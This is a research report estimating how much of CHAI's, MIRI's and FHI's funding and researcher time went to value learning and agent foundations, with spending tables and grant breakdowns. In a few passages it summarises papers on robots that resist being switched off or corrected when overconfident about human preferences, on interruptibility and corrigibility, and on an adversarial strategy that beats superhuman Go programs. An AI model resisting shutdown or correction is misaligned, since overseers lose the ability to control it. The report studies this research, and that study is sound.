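The papers in the narrow count use many kinds of evidence about what people want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function a designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted. That evidence is fairly reliable in the situations the robot trained on but may mislead it elsewhere, so the robot has a reason to be cautious in unfamiliar places. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Shah and colleagues showed that a machine can learn something about people's preferences from a single snapshot of the world, without watching anyone, because the world has been partly shaped by what people have done.

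Some papers were hard to place. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a robot that lets a person switch it off because it thinks the person knows best. This works only while the robot is unsure what people want. If it starts from bad assumptions and wrongly concludes that it knows their preferences perfectly, it can resist. Russell presents the paper as a partial solution to the problem of machines that refuse correction, so it goes in the broad count, as does Milli and colleagues' *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). Treating both as papers about learning preferences would raise the narrow count for 2017 to seven papers out of 11. But two papers already in that count have modest aims. One is about whether people want a self-driving car to drive as they do, and the other is about inferring a person's goal during a task shared with a robot. Excluding these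 two as well as the obedience papers would lower the narrow count to three.

The 2019 counts are similarly uncertain. Two papers from that year predict human decisions, and two more examine how useful it is for a machine to model the people it works with. All four are about how people behave rather than what they want, so neither count includes them. Including them would raise the narrow count from nine papers to 13.

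The choice of sample affects the shares even more than these judgements do. Of all 88 technical publications for 2017 and 2019, including those from Cornell, Michigan and Griffiths's laboratory, 16 (18 per cent) are in the narrow count and 33 per cent are in the broad count. The outputs Russell chose to describe individually in 2020 exclude the Cornell and Michigan groups. Leaving out the books, 13 of these 20 papers (65 per cent) are in the narrow count and 16 (80 per cent) are in the broad count. These last two shares are best treated as upper limits, because a director choosing highlights will favour work that fits the centre's stated mission.

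The figure of 39 per cent is more credible than either extreme, but it could be too low or too high. Abbeel and Dragan had large research groups with other sources of money, so if CHAI's gifts went mainly to students working on human preferences, the figure is too low. It could be too high because CHAI also paid for workshops, policy advice and public talks, which a count of papers leaves out. The count also treats a short theoretical paper and a long experiment with people and robots as equal, although they take very different amounts of work.

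CHAI, the leading centre for value learning, also did a little agent-foundations research, and did not regard MIRI's work of this kind as a rival to its own. In 2019 Andrew Critch, a research scientist at CHAI, published a result he had started at MIRI. It shows how two programs with limited computing power can cooperate if each can examine the other, without an endless regress in which each must first verify that the other will cooperate. The paper is in the full list but not in the main sample, because Critch was its only author. In 2020, Russell also planned work on embedded agency, the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about, and hoped to collaborate with MIRI on it. He thought a full theory of beneficial AI with meaningful guarantees would need it.

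### How much went to value learning

The table shows each total for 2016 to 2021 multiplied by these shares. The main estimates use 39 per cent for the narrow count and 59 per cent for the broad count, and the ranges in brackets use the lowest and highest shares. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Measure | Total | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy commitments | 18.7 | 7.2 (3.4–12.1) | 11.0 (6.2–14.9) |
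| Open Philanthropy grants, annualised | 9.1 | 3.5 (1.7–5.9) | 5.4 (3.0–7.3) |
| Estimated CHAI spending | 13.6 | 5.3 (2.5–8.9) | 8.0 (4.5–10.9) |
| Researcher-years | 79 | 31 (14–51) | 47 (26–63) |

A better breakdown of the research would tighten these ranges more than better financial accounts would. The highest narrow share is about three and a half times the lowest, while the estimate of CHAI's total spending is less than twice the most cautious total for Open Philanthropy's grants.

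Farquhar's 2017 spreadsheet contains two errors about CHAI that roughly cancel out. He expected the centre to spend only $0.50 million that year, less than half of what the founding grant alone provided. He also described the whole centre as working on IRL, when only about two-fifths of its research was value learning in the narrow sense. Applying that share to spending of $1.1 million to $1.5 million gives between $0.43 million and $0.58 million for value learning, which is close to his figure. The narrow ratio of 2.9 to 1 between MIRI's "Logic" budget and value learning in 2017 therefore needs little correction for CHAI.

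Money alone can be a misleading measure of research effort. CHAI spent an estimated $172,000 or so per researcher-year, compared with about $250,000 for each of MIRI's technical researchers in 2016. The same sum therefore bought nearly one and a half times as much researcher time at CHAI, most of it from doctoral students.

### CHAI after 2021

The renewal brought in more money while value learning was becoming a smaller part of the centre's research. Russell grouped the work from May 2022 to May 2023 under five headings: assistance games (CHAI's later name for CIRL and its extensions), recommender systems, attacks on AI systems, cooperation between agents, and the effects of AI on society. He gave particular attention to a simple strategy that beats superhuman Go programs, although no human player would fall for it. By the same rule as before, three of that year's 14 technical papers belong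 in the narrow count and four in the broad count.

Three papers out of 14 is 21 per cent, and 21 per cent of the renewal's $2.39 million a year is about $0.5 million. In 2017, 45 per cent of the founding grant's $1.11 million a year also came to about $0.5 million. Open Philanthropy's annual support for CHAI more than doubled, but judging by these small samples, the part that went to value learning stayed about the same. If so, the $7.2 million estimate for commitments is too high, because most of the renewal paid for work after 2021.

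In 2023 CHAI still relied on gifts from independent donors, though the National Science Foundation had paid for a workshop in October 2022. The five-year renewal ended in January 2026 if it began with the award, or in August 2026 if it began when the founding grant ran out. Russell's 2023 account doesn't cover who has supported the centre in 2025 and 2026, or how much of its current research is on value learning.

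## Dividing MIRI's budget and staff between the two kinds of research

Funders placed few restrictions on what MIRI studied. Only about a tenth of the $1.58 million it raised in 2015 came as project grants from the Future of Life Institute, and MIRI could spend most of the rest as it chose. The best way to divide its budget is therefore by how its researchers used their time. By that measure, value learning in the narrow sense took about 5 per cent of its spending in 2015, 15 per cent in 2016 and 9 per cent in 2017. Outsiders cannot calculate a share for later years because MIRI kept much of its research private.

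### How the split works

If one of an institute's four researchers works on value learning, a quarter of the whole budget, including rent, administration and fundraising, counts as value-learning money. This assumes that overheads are split in the same proportions as research time. The assumption suits MIRI fairly well, because in its August strategy update MIRI (2016) described nearly all its other activities as ways of producing more good alignment research, at MIRI or elsewhere.

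Some of the money was for neither kind of research. In 2015 donors earmarked $80,480 for AI Impacts, a forecasting project that MIRI supported. In a public Q&A in October 2016, MIRI (2016) estimated that its staff did about six hours of research for every hour of outreach. Excluding outreach would reduce every dollar figure below by about a seventh, but it wouldn't change value learning's share of the research.

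Even MIRI's private records wouldn't give an exact split. Staff kept rough logs of their hours, typically 40 to 50 a week, and what they worked on. Malo Bourgon, the chief operating officer, put little weight on these logs, especially for researchers, who often had ideas away from their desks.

### What MIRI spent and whom it employed

MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reports that it spent $1.65 million in 2015 and $1.75 million in 2016. In December 2017, MIRI (2017) put the 2016 figure at $1.73 million. The table compares MIRI's forecast and actual spending in millions of dollars.

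| Year | Forecast | Actual spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | not given | 1.65 |
| 2016 | 1.83 | 1.73 to 1.75 |
| 2017 | 2.25 (range 2.1 to 2.5) | just under 2.1 |
| 2018 | 2.8 | just over 3.75 |

The final figures for 2017 and 2018 come from MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) and *2018 in review* (2019). Using the 2017 forecast instead would overstate that year's spending by about 7 per cent.

MIRI began 2015 with three core researchers: Eliezer Yudkowsky, Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares. Soares gave up his research post in June to become executive director. Four more researchers joined during the year: Patrick LaVictoire in March, Jessica Taylor in August, Andrew Critch in September and Scott Garrabrant in December. The months each person spent as a researcher add up to about 4.1 researcher-years, so MIRI spent roughly $400,000 per researcher-year.

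That cost looks high partly because the count leaves out three interns and seven research associates, who worked part-time for MIRI from other institutions and whom MIRI began to pay that year. But it includes Yudkowsky as a full-time researcher, although he also finished a very long Harry Potter novel in 2015.

### How little value learning MIRI did in 2015

In a review of the year, Malo Bourgon (2016) called value learning and related problems "low-priority" and reported no big advances on them. He listed 14 pieces of new research under the headings of MIRI's agenda. Six dealt with logical uncertainty and realistic world-models, four with decision theory, two with error tolerance, one with Vingean reflection and one with value specification. Four of the 14 were unpublished results on agent foundations, and the other ten were papers.

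The paper on value specification was *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* by Kaj Sotala, an associate who also held the small Future of Life Institute grant for work on moral concepts. No member of MIRI's core team wrote a new value-learning paper that year, though MIRI released Soares's *The Value Learning Problem*, which he had written for the 2014 agenda.

Counting papers may miss work in progress. Malo Bourgon mentions that MIRI took part in a Future of Life Institute project that someone else administered. This was probably Owain Evans's project on inferring the preferences of people who plan badly, because MIRI's *July 2015 Newsletter* (2015) describes a collaboration between Evans and Taylor, who was about to start at MIRI.

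Two rough calculations put value learning's share at about 10 per cent. One paper out of ten was on value learning, and Taylor's five months at MIRI in 2015 were also 10 per cent of the core team's time, if she spent all of them working with Evans. Both calculations probably overstate the share, because Sotala's paper would have cost MIRI less than one by a full-time employee, and Taylor was an author of four of the other nine papers. A reasonable estimate is 5 per cent, with a range of 2 to 10 per cent. The 5 and 2 per cent figures are judgements, since MIRI published nothing from which to calculate them.

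The broad count also includes error tolerance, which MIRI treated as a medium priority in 2015. The broad count covers three of the ten papers, or three of the 14 pieces of research if unpublished results are included. This suggests a share of about 20 per cent, with a range of 10 to 30 per cent. One of the three papers, *Safely Interruptible Agents*, was by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong, who was both a MIRI associate and an FHI researcher.

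### What the progress scores can tell us

MIRI rated its own progress in each research area from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). The table combines the scores and forecasts in MIRI's 2017 update with the 2017 results in MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018). Naturalized induction, in the first row, is the problem of learning about a world that contains the learner.

| Research area | 2015 forecast | 2015 score | 2016 forecast | 2016 score | 2017 forecast | 2017 score |
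|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Error tolerance | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Value specification | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Each of these scores depends on the most important result of the year, so one modest result in decision theory earns the same score as ten modest results. The scores therefore don't measure shares of effort.

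The score of 5 for logical uncertainty in 2015 shows how this works. Bourgon thought the year's most important advance was probably dividing the problem into two parts. One part is to make probabilities respect known logical relations. For example, if a calculation can't output both 3 and 7, their probabilities should add up to no more than 1. The other is to learn from patterns, so that someone who has seen enough digits of π comes to expect 3 and 8 equally often. MIRI found a separate algorithm for each part, but the two seemed incompatible. In 2016 Garrabrant developed logical induction, a method of reasoning under logical uncertainty, from an idea he had on his walk to work. Soares regarded it as serious progress on at least two of MIRI's big open problems.

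In 2016, MIRI also scored its progress at 4 on Vingean reflection, which it had made a lower priority that year, but at only 1 on error tolerance and 2 on value specification, which it had made much higher priorities. Some of the researchers' time went into problems that turned out to be harder than expected.

The forecasts are a better guide to effort, though still a rough one. Soares based his 2017 forecasts on how many hours researchers would put into each area and how easy he thought progress would be. Garrabrant, who took over the forecasting in 2018, expected his numbers to give a rough sense of where researchers' attention would go. The forecast for value specification rose from 1 to 3 in 2016, then returned to 1 in 2017 and stayed there in 2018. That fits with a short burst of work on value learning.

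### The machine-learning agenda

In May 2016, MIRI announced its second research programme, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", led by Taylor. It aimed to develop theory that would help align very capable AI systems if they resembled the machine learning of the day. In a discussion of MIRI's fundraising, staff said the programme started from a fairly pessimistic scenario, in which researchers had little time left and AI systems were no easier to understand than existing deep learning.

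The agenda was mainly about error tolerance and value specification, but MIRI never published how it divided its budget and staff between them. According to a MIRI newsletter (2016), the agenda's topics included impact measures (ways to limit a system's side effects) and mild optimization (getting a system to pursue a goal without taking it to extremes). Neither involves working out what people want, so not all of the agenda counts as value learning in the narrow sense.

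In its August strategy update, MIRI expected the programme to take "about half of our research efforts going forward". In that month's newsletter, MIRI (2016) described the share as half of the research team. MIRI also named the people it expected to work on each agenda.

| Agenda | Core research staff | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire, Andrew Critch, Ryan Carey (from September) | Stuart Armstrong |
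| Agent foundations | Benya Fallenstein, Scott Garrabrant | Kaya Fallenstein, Abram Demski, Vanessa Kosoy, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen |

Yudkowsky and Soares are missing from the table because they planned to divide their time between the research problems and writing for a wider audience. Demski was still finishing a doctorate and would not join the staff until late 2016 or early 2017.

By headcount, the machine-learning agenda had five of 11 people, or 45 per cent. Its share of core staff time was higher. From July to December, Taylor, LaVictoire and Critch supplied half a year each and Carey a third of a year, which is about 60 per cent of the core team's time if Yudkowsky spent half of his on agent foundations. But the people on the machine-learning side also did other work. Taylor, for example, co-wrote the logical induction paper, which MIRI released that September. MIRI's own estimate of a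 half is therefore plausible, and 40 to 60 per cent is a fair range.

In October Soares wrote that MIRI was splitting its research time between the two agendas, which is some evidence that the plan took effect. He also thought MIRI had spent too long that year writing up results and proposals, such as the logical induction paper and the machine-learning agenda. So some of the time MIRI spent on the new agenda went into describing the research problems.

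### How the agenda ended

The machine-learning agenda faded in the first half of 2017, and MIRI never announced a closing date. In March Soares forecast only limited public progress that year on error tolerance and value specification. That spring Taylor, who led the agenda, was working with Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat on whether an idealised learning procedure could produce parts with harmful goals of their own. MIRI thought this question was closest to naturalized induction, so she was by then spending at least some of her time on agent foundations.

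By July, Taylor and LaVictoire had left. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) links a shift in research priorities to their departure and the arrival of four full-time researchers: Demski, Eisenstat, Benson-Tilsen and Marcello Herreshoff. In October 2016, MIRI had hoped that its next couple of recruits after Demski and the mathematician Mihály Bárász would work on machine learning, but at least three of the four had already worked on logical uncertainty or decision theory.

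MIRI later gave two explanations for the change. It said it still considered the problems highly important but had found them "less obviously tractable" than its other research. It also said it had spent less than planned in 2017 because the people working on the agenda had moved on to other projects, on good terms. MIRI did not say whether the researchers left because the work was going badly or the work stopped because they left. Soares's low forecasts came months before MIRI announced the departures, which suggests that hopes for the agenda fell first. But he may already have known that Taylor and LaVictoire were leaving.

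For dividing the budget, June 2017 is a sensible end date, although some related work continued. MIRI held a workshop on the agenda in 2017 and said late in 2018 that it still returned to the problems regularly.

### A worked estimate for 2016

MIRI spent $1.75 million in 2016. Half of that, or $0.875 million, covers July to December. Half of the research effort in those months gives the machine-learning agenda about $0.44 million. This would be the agenda's contribution to value learning only if every project in it belonged in the narrow count. If half of the agenda was value specification and the other half error tolerance, the contribution was $0.22 million:

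$1.75 million × ½ (part of the year) × ½ (research time) × ½ (value specification) = $0.22 million

The calculation rests on five assumptions. The table changes them one at a time, starting each time from $0.22 million.

| Assumption | Alternative | Result ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI spent $1.75 million | $1.73 million | 0.22 |
| Work began in July | May | 0.29 |
| | August | 0.18 |
| The agenda took half of research time | 40 per cent | 0.18 |
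| | 60 per cent | 0.26 |
| Half of the agenda was value learning | A quarter | 0.11 |
| | All of it | 0.44 |
| Overheads, including outreach, follow research time | Leave out outreach | 0.19 |

The assumption about what was in the agenda affects the estimate most and has the least evidence behind it. "Value specification" is slightly wider than value learning, since it includes philosophical questions about what a system should value, so counting a full half is slightly too high. The start date could change the result by up to a third. Choosing between MIRI's two figures for total spending makes no visible difference.

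MIRI presumably also did a little value learning in the first half of the year, though it spent much of that time writing up earlier results and meeting other researchers. If value learning took the same 5 per cent as in 2015, this adds $0.04 million and brings the estimate for the whole year to $0.26 million. The broad count includes the whole agenda, at $0.44 million, and adds $0.18 million for the first half of the year, for a total of $0.61 million after rounding.

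### Estimates for 2015 and 2017

The 2015 calculation is shorter because MIRI had only one agenda. Five per cent of $1.65 million is $0.08 million, and the broad share of 20 per cent is $0.33 million.

Spending in 2017 is harder to estimate. If the machine-learning agenda had kept half of MIRI's research time until the end of June, it would have cost $0.52 million. That is too high for a main estimate, because Taylor was working partly on another problem and MIRI had begun exploratory research it did not intend to publish. A quarter is more likely, which gives $0.26 million for the agenda, including $0.13 million for the half that was value learning. Adding 5 per cent of research time for July to December, as in 2015, brings the narrow estimate for the year to $0.18 million.

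The small allowance for the second half of 2017 is for value learning work that continued after Taylor left. MIRI listed three such pieces among the year's notable results on trustworthy delegation: Kosoy's "Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning", Demski's argument that a value-learning system needs a stable way to refer to the values it should learn, and Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. Carey's paper belongs in the broad count because it concerns whether a CIRL robot will accept correction. MIRI nevertheless gave value specification a score of 1 for the year.

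The table shows the main estimates, with ranges in brackets, in millions of dollars.

| Year | Total spending | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1.65 | 0.08 (0.03–0.17) | 0.33 (0.17–0.50) |
| 2016 | 1.75 | 0.26 (0.11–0.48) | 0.61 (0.44–0.79) |
| 2017 | 2.10 | 0.18 (0.05–0.50) | 0.47 (0.21–0.84) |

The ranges combine the less certain assumptions. The machine-learning agenda is assumed to take 40 to 60 per cent of research time in the second half of 2016 and 10 to 50 per cent in the first half of 2017. In both periods, value learning is assumed to make up between a quarter and three-quarters of that agenda. For all other months, the ranges use the lowest and highest shares for 2015.

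Over the three years, MIRI spent about $0.5 million out of $5.5 million on value learning in the narrow sense. Making every uncertain assumption in favour of value learning raises that figure to only $1.1 million, or about a fifth of the total. In the broad sense, MIRI spent about $1.4 million, or a quarter. Most of the remaining money went to agent foundations and an unknown amount of exploratory research in 2017.

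These figures also show that part of Farquhar's "Logic" entry for MIRI belongs in the broad count. MIRI's plan implied $1.00 million for the machine-learning agenda in 2017, but the agenda ended early, so less than half of that amount should move.

The same shares can be used to estimate researcher time. The core team supplied about 4.1 researcher-years in 2015 and about 5.8 in 2016, if Yudkowsky gave half his time to writing and Carey worked from September. MIRI therefore spent about $300,000 per researcher-year in 2016, and at that rate its 2017 budget paid for about seven researcher-years. By this estimate, value learning in the narrow sense took 0.2 researcher-years in 2015, 0.9 in 2016 and 0.6 in 2017. The total of 1.7 is less than one full-time researcher would have supplied over the three years. The broad count comes to about 4.4 researcher-years. Neither total includes the associates'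 own hours, an omission that matters because Sotala, Kosoy and Armstrong did some of the work closest to value learning.

### Why the split stops at 2017

MIRI's research became much harder to classify after 2017. MIRI began a new programme that year, and its *2018 update* (2018) explains its decision to share less research by default. Garrabrant had expected some of the 2018 research to stay private, but more of it did than he expected. MIRI did not publish a figure for the private share.

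MIRI described the new programme in general terms, as work on new low-level foundations for optimization, ways to make parts of a system's thinking transparent, and experiments on alignment problems that MIRI considered deep. The work needed a lot of software. None of these themes is value learning, although the experiments could have included some.

MIRI's new research categories also make its work on value learning hard to separate from other work. In 2017 Garrabrant reorganised the agent-foundations agenda and put most of the work on Vingean reflection, error tolerance and value learning under "robust delegation", which covers building a capable agent that people can trust with a task. MIRI acknowledged that the new categories made its past forecasting look better than it was. In 2016 it had expected too little progress on Vingean reflection and too much on error tolerance and value learning,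 and these errors cancelled out when it combined the three areas.

MIRI's public list of results for 2018 has eight results and posts under robust delegation. Judging by their titles, two of them were about learning what people want: Armstrong's "Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents" and a post by Demski on stable pointers to value. The decision theory list was longer, with well over a dozen entries by most ways of counting. But MIRI warned that the public results were a poor guide to its overall progress. A share calculated from them would apply only to the public part of the research, whose size is unknown.

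The link between overheads and research time was also weaker in 2018. MIRI spent about $300,000 on securing, renovating and furnishing a new office, and exceeded its forecast for internships by about $170,000. It also ran eight workshops for programmers who were considering work on alignment. MIRI spent this money to prepare for growth, so it would make little sense to divide it according to what the existing researchers were studying. If value learning had again taken 5 per cent of research time, for example, the method would assign it about $15,000 of the office spending.

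### MIRI's research staff from 2018 to 2026

MIRI wanted engineers for its new programme because much of the work was programming. Its first two, Jesse Liptrap and Nick Tarleton, arrived in 2017. It then set out to add ten research staff by the end of 2019. Three joined in 2018: Ben Weinstein-Raun, James Payor and Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer. MIRI (2019) reported in December that its research team had doubled in two years. It was still adding people that winter, including the software engineer Jeremy Schlatter and Seraphina Nix, who was due to start in February 2020.

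In December 2020 Soares judged that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed", an assessment Malo Bourgon later quoted when he was chief executive. In 2021 and 2022 MIRI supported both that programme and agent foundations on a smaller scale while it looked for a better plan.

Agent foundations lasted seven years longer at MIRI than the machine-learning agenda did. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (abramdemski, 2024) wrote in August 2024 that MIRI had eliminated its agent-foundations team as part of its change of strategy, and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. A commenter on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter (MIRI, 2024) said that a new network had applied for money on behalf of several former MIRI researchers but had received relatively little. The commenter worried most that the field no longer had an institutional home.

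A member of MIRI's communications staff (MIRI, 2024) said that some alignment research continued, "though much less than before". At the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) planned to hire more communications specialists and more researchers in technical governance, the study of how to make rules about AI workable and enforceable.

MIRI spent $6.51 million in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2026), which takes the figure from MIRI's public filing. That was nearly four times what it spent in 2016. MIRI also closed its main agent foundations team in 2024. In 2026 MIRI's Technical Governance Team was working on how to avoid catastrophe through AI governance. One of its researchers, Aaron Scher, was studying how countries could verify that others were keeping to an agreement on AI.

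## Finding value-learning work inside the Future of Humanity Institute

Open Philanthropy's grants to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) total about $20.4 million, but FHI's value-learning research, which studied how to infer what people want, probably cost between $0.14 million and $0.43 million from 2014 to 2017. One researcher, Owain Evans, did about half of that research or more. The figures for later years are mostly guesswork.

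### Why the headline grants mislead

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1,620,452 in general support. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017), FHI planned to add £1 million of this, about a year's spending, to its reserves of about £327,000, and to hire junior staff with the rest. Most of FHI's income came from academic grants that arrived irregularly, and larger reserves would let it offer people jobs without waiting for the next grant. Counting the full £1.62 million as research done in 2017 would therefore overstate that research by at least £1 million.

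Open Philanthropy's reasons for the grant had little to do with value learning. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant, had been a research fellow at FHI in 2013 and 2014. He particularly admired the strategic thinking of FHI's director, Nick Bostrom, and hoped the money would help Bostrom produce more. He also valued FHI's technical work with DeepMind, but Open Philanthropy thought FHI's expertise in machine learning was somewhat limited.

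The July 2018 awards were much larger. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018) puts the maximum at £13,428,434 over three years. The largest parts were for a training programme led by Owen Cotton-Barratt, biosecurity research and FHI's Governance of AI Program, which studied the politics and regulation of AI. FHI named technical AI safety among the fields that would benefit, but did not give a separate figure for it.

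Open Philanthropy lists $12,250,810 for these awards, which is the amount it had committed so far. The £13.4 million is the most it might give, so the two figures are not conversions of each other. At the exchange rate on the 2017 grant, about $1.23 to the pound, the committed money comes to roughly £10 million, or three-quarters of the maximum. Good Ventures gave a different dollar figure, $12,066,810, after an update in September 2019.

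FHI spent less than the amount committed. According to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), only £6 million was certain from the start, and the rest was for recruiting staff. Sandberg writes that a large part of the grant remained unspent because Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had little administrative capacity for hiring and later stopped it altogether.

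Open Philanthropy lists eight grants to FHI, including these two.

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Biosecurity and pandemic preparedness | $115,652 |
| General support | $1,995,425 |
| Work on global catastrophic risks | $12,250,810 |
| New doctoral positions | $939,263 |
| Research Scholars Programme | $1,586,224 |
| Research Scholars programmes (2021) | $3,121,861 |
| Survey of economists | $30,000 |
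| Administration and operations | $400,000 |
| Total | $20,439,235 |

None of these grants was specifically for value learning. FHI's other funders paid for an equally wide range of subjects. The reinsurance company Amlin gave £0.9 million for research on systemic risk in insurance, and the European Research Council gave €2 million for a project on making decisions under deep uncertainty. The only practical way to find the value-learning work is to look at what individual researchers did.

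### Owain Evans's project

Evans joined FHI in 2015, and that July he won $227,212 from the Future of Life Institute for "Inferring Human Values: Learning 'Ought', not 'Is'". This was about an eighth of the $1.8 million that FHI researchers received in the same round. Most of the rest went to a centre for AI strategy run jointly with Cambridge.

The project dealt with people who act less effectively than inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) usually assumes. One well-studied example is hyperbolic discounting, in which people give too much weight to immediate rewards.

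For example, suppose someone weighs each option by dividing its value by one plus the number of days until it arrives. They can have a treat worth 4 in seven days or a reward worth 10 in ten days. The treat weighs 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5 and the reward weighs 10 ÷ 11 = 0.91, so they plan to wait for the reward. A week later, the treat is available immediately and weighs 4, while the reward is still three days away and weighs 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5, so they take the treat. A program that assumes consistent planning would overestimate how much they like the treat or underestimate how much they care about the future.

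Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, describes two papers from the project. In the first, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans and his colleagues wrote a program that finds the combination of preferences and any false beliefs or inconsistent planning that best explains what someone does. They tested it on simulated agents moving around a simple grid, and it recovered the agents' preferences accurately.

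Evans's team also asked several hundred people online to explain the same kinds of behaviour. The participants mentioned false beliefs and inconsistency without prompting, and generally inferred much the same preferences as the program. The team treated these human judgements as the correct answers. That is reasonable for simple everyday situations, but people often misread each other in harder ones, so the result doesn't show that the program would work in those.

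The second paper, *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents*, added agents that plan only roughly, look only a short way ahead, or procrastinate. It showed that a program that assumes perfect planning can be wrong about these agents' preferences by any amount, and that a single short model can handle all these limitations. The project was also meant to find out whether this approach could let an AI system learn all of human values, but neither paper settled that question.

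Both papers appeared in late 2015, so soon after the award that some of the research probably began before the money arrived. In spring 2016 Evans started a free online textbook, *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, to explain IRL to people who knew mathematics and programming but not machine learning. His research assistant Daniel Filan wrote substantial parts of it, and the software engineer John Salvatier worked on the accompanying code. They published it in April 2017. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) mentions Evans and Stuart Russell in its review of the grant programme's second year, for their work on better methods of IRL.

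By then Evans was moving towards other subjects. Two projects Kumar lists as under way in 2016 belong only in the broad count. One was about predicting the judgement a person would reach after long deliberation, using evidence that is easier to collect. The other was about how occasional human feedback can keep a learning system away from catastrophic or irreversible actions. Evans later worked on *Trial without Error* (2017), in which a person blocks unsafe actions during training. In 2017 he also helped publish a survey of when AI researchers expected machines to outperform people, which belongs in neither count.

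The grant covers only part of what this work cost. Kumar lists Evans as "FHI-Amlin Postdoctoral Research Fellow", a title that would suggest he worked on insurance. The University of Oxford later listed him as Alexander Tamas Research Scientist, a post in a separate AI initiative at FHI. These records don't show how much of his salary came from each source. An estimate based on his time avoids this problem, but adding the $227,212 to it would count some of the same work twice.

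### Who else worked on value learning?

Stuart Armstrong worked on many subjects at FHI, including the spread of intelligent life between galaxies. Much of his AI work was about control. He co-wrote *Corrigibility* (2015) and *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), which describes ways to interrupt a learning system repeatedly without the system learning from the interruptions. Both papers belong only in the broad count.

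Armstrong turned to value learning later. In its update for July to September 2016, the Future of Humanity Institute (2016) reported that he was working on a sequel to the interruptibility paper and looking into cooperative IRL. An update from the institute in early 2017 lists value learning as one of five subjects on which he was developing ideas, along with interruptibility, low-impact AI, qualia (the felt qualities of experience) and oracles (AI systems that only answer questions). By the middle of that year, according to the *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (Future of Humanity Institute, 2017), he was writing a paper on value learning with Jan Leike and another on oracles and low-impact AI.

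These updates are the best evidence of how Armstrong divided his time, but they list his subjects without the hours he spent on each. If he split his time equally among the five subjects, value learning took 20 per cent of it in early 2017. Half his time is a sensible upper limit for that year, because he had at least one other paper in progress and several collaborations. Armstrong also did some paid work for MIRI, so MIRI's budget may include a few of his hours too.

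Daniel Dewey's work is harder to assess. He was still at FHI in early 2015, when the institute mentioned him in a post about an open letter on AI. Sandberg's account of FHI's safety research cites none of his papers. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* describes his field as machine ethics and long-term AI safety, which could include a good deal of value learning or none. The estimate below therefore assumes that he spent between zero and a quarter of his time on value learning in 2014 and early 2015.

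Leike joined FHI in 2016 and moved to DeepMind that year, but remained an associate. *FHI Annual Review 2016* describes a paper he wrote with Evans, Salvatier and David Krueger about agents that incur a penalty whenever they check how much reward they have earned. The upper estimate for the broad count includes the paper because this problem resembles learning from feedback that takes people time to give.

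The same review shows how small this group was within FHI. It lists four main research areas: technical AI safety, AI strategy, biotechnology and macrostrategy, Bostrom's term for studying how present actions affect humanity's long-term future. Even some of the technical safety work had nothing to do with human preferences. Eric Drexler, for example, was studying how AI systems might safely automate the development of better AI. FHI planned to give AI strategy more attention in 2017.

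Job advertisements don't help to separate these subjects. *The Future of Humanity Institute Is Hiring!* (Conn, 2015) announced four postdoctoral posts for people with backgrounds in fields such as computer science, mathematics, economics, technology policy or philosophy.

### Decision theory and other agent foundations

Ben Levinstein, who was at FHI from 2015 until the summer of 2016, produced its clearest example of agent-foundations work. He and Nate Soares of MIRI wrote *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper on decision theory. Levinstein's other paper from this period, *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, is about how to judge the accuracy of beliefs. It counts as agent foundations only if the term covers work loosely related to MIRI's programme, so only the upper estimate includes it.

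Leike contributed *A formal solution to the grain of truth problem*, which he wrote with Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein of MIRI. To learn how an opponent behaves, a player usually has to start by giving the opponent's real strategy at least a small probability. The grain of truth problem is that this is hard to arrange when each player is reasoning about others as sophisticated as itself. Leike presented the paper in mid-2016, so he may have done much of the research before he reached FHI.

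FHI also hosted a week-long MIRI mathematics workshop in November 2013 and another joint workshop in July 2014, and ten people from MIRI came to Oxford for a week in May 2016. The estimates leave out these meetings because a week is only 2 per cent of a working year, and the 2016 meeting also covered AI policy, geopolitics and value alignment.

The more important classification decision was to exclude FHI's philosophical work on rational choice from agent foundations. Its researchers studied how to act when unsure which moral theory is right, whether a tiny chance of an enormous benefit should dominate a decision, and how to reason from the fact that one exists at all. These questions overlap with decision theory, but FHI mainly asked them about people making choices about the future, not about the design of reasoning machines. A looser definition of agent foundations would reverse the comparison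 at FHI, because the European Research Council's €2 million for decisions under uncertainty is more than four times the highest estimate for value learning from 2014 to 2017.

### Researcher-years from 2014 to 2017

The table gives low and high estimates in researcher-years. The broad count includes the narrow count.

| Researcher | Time at FHI | Value learning, narrow | Value learning, broad | Agent foundations |
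|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owain Evans | From 2015 | 0.9–2.0 | 1.4–2.6 | 0 |
| Stuart Armstrong | Whole period | 0.3–1.2 | 1.6–3.2 | 0–0.4 |
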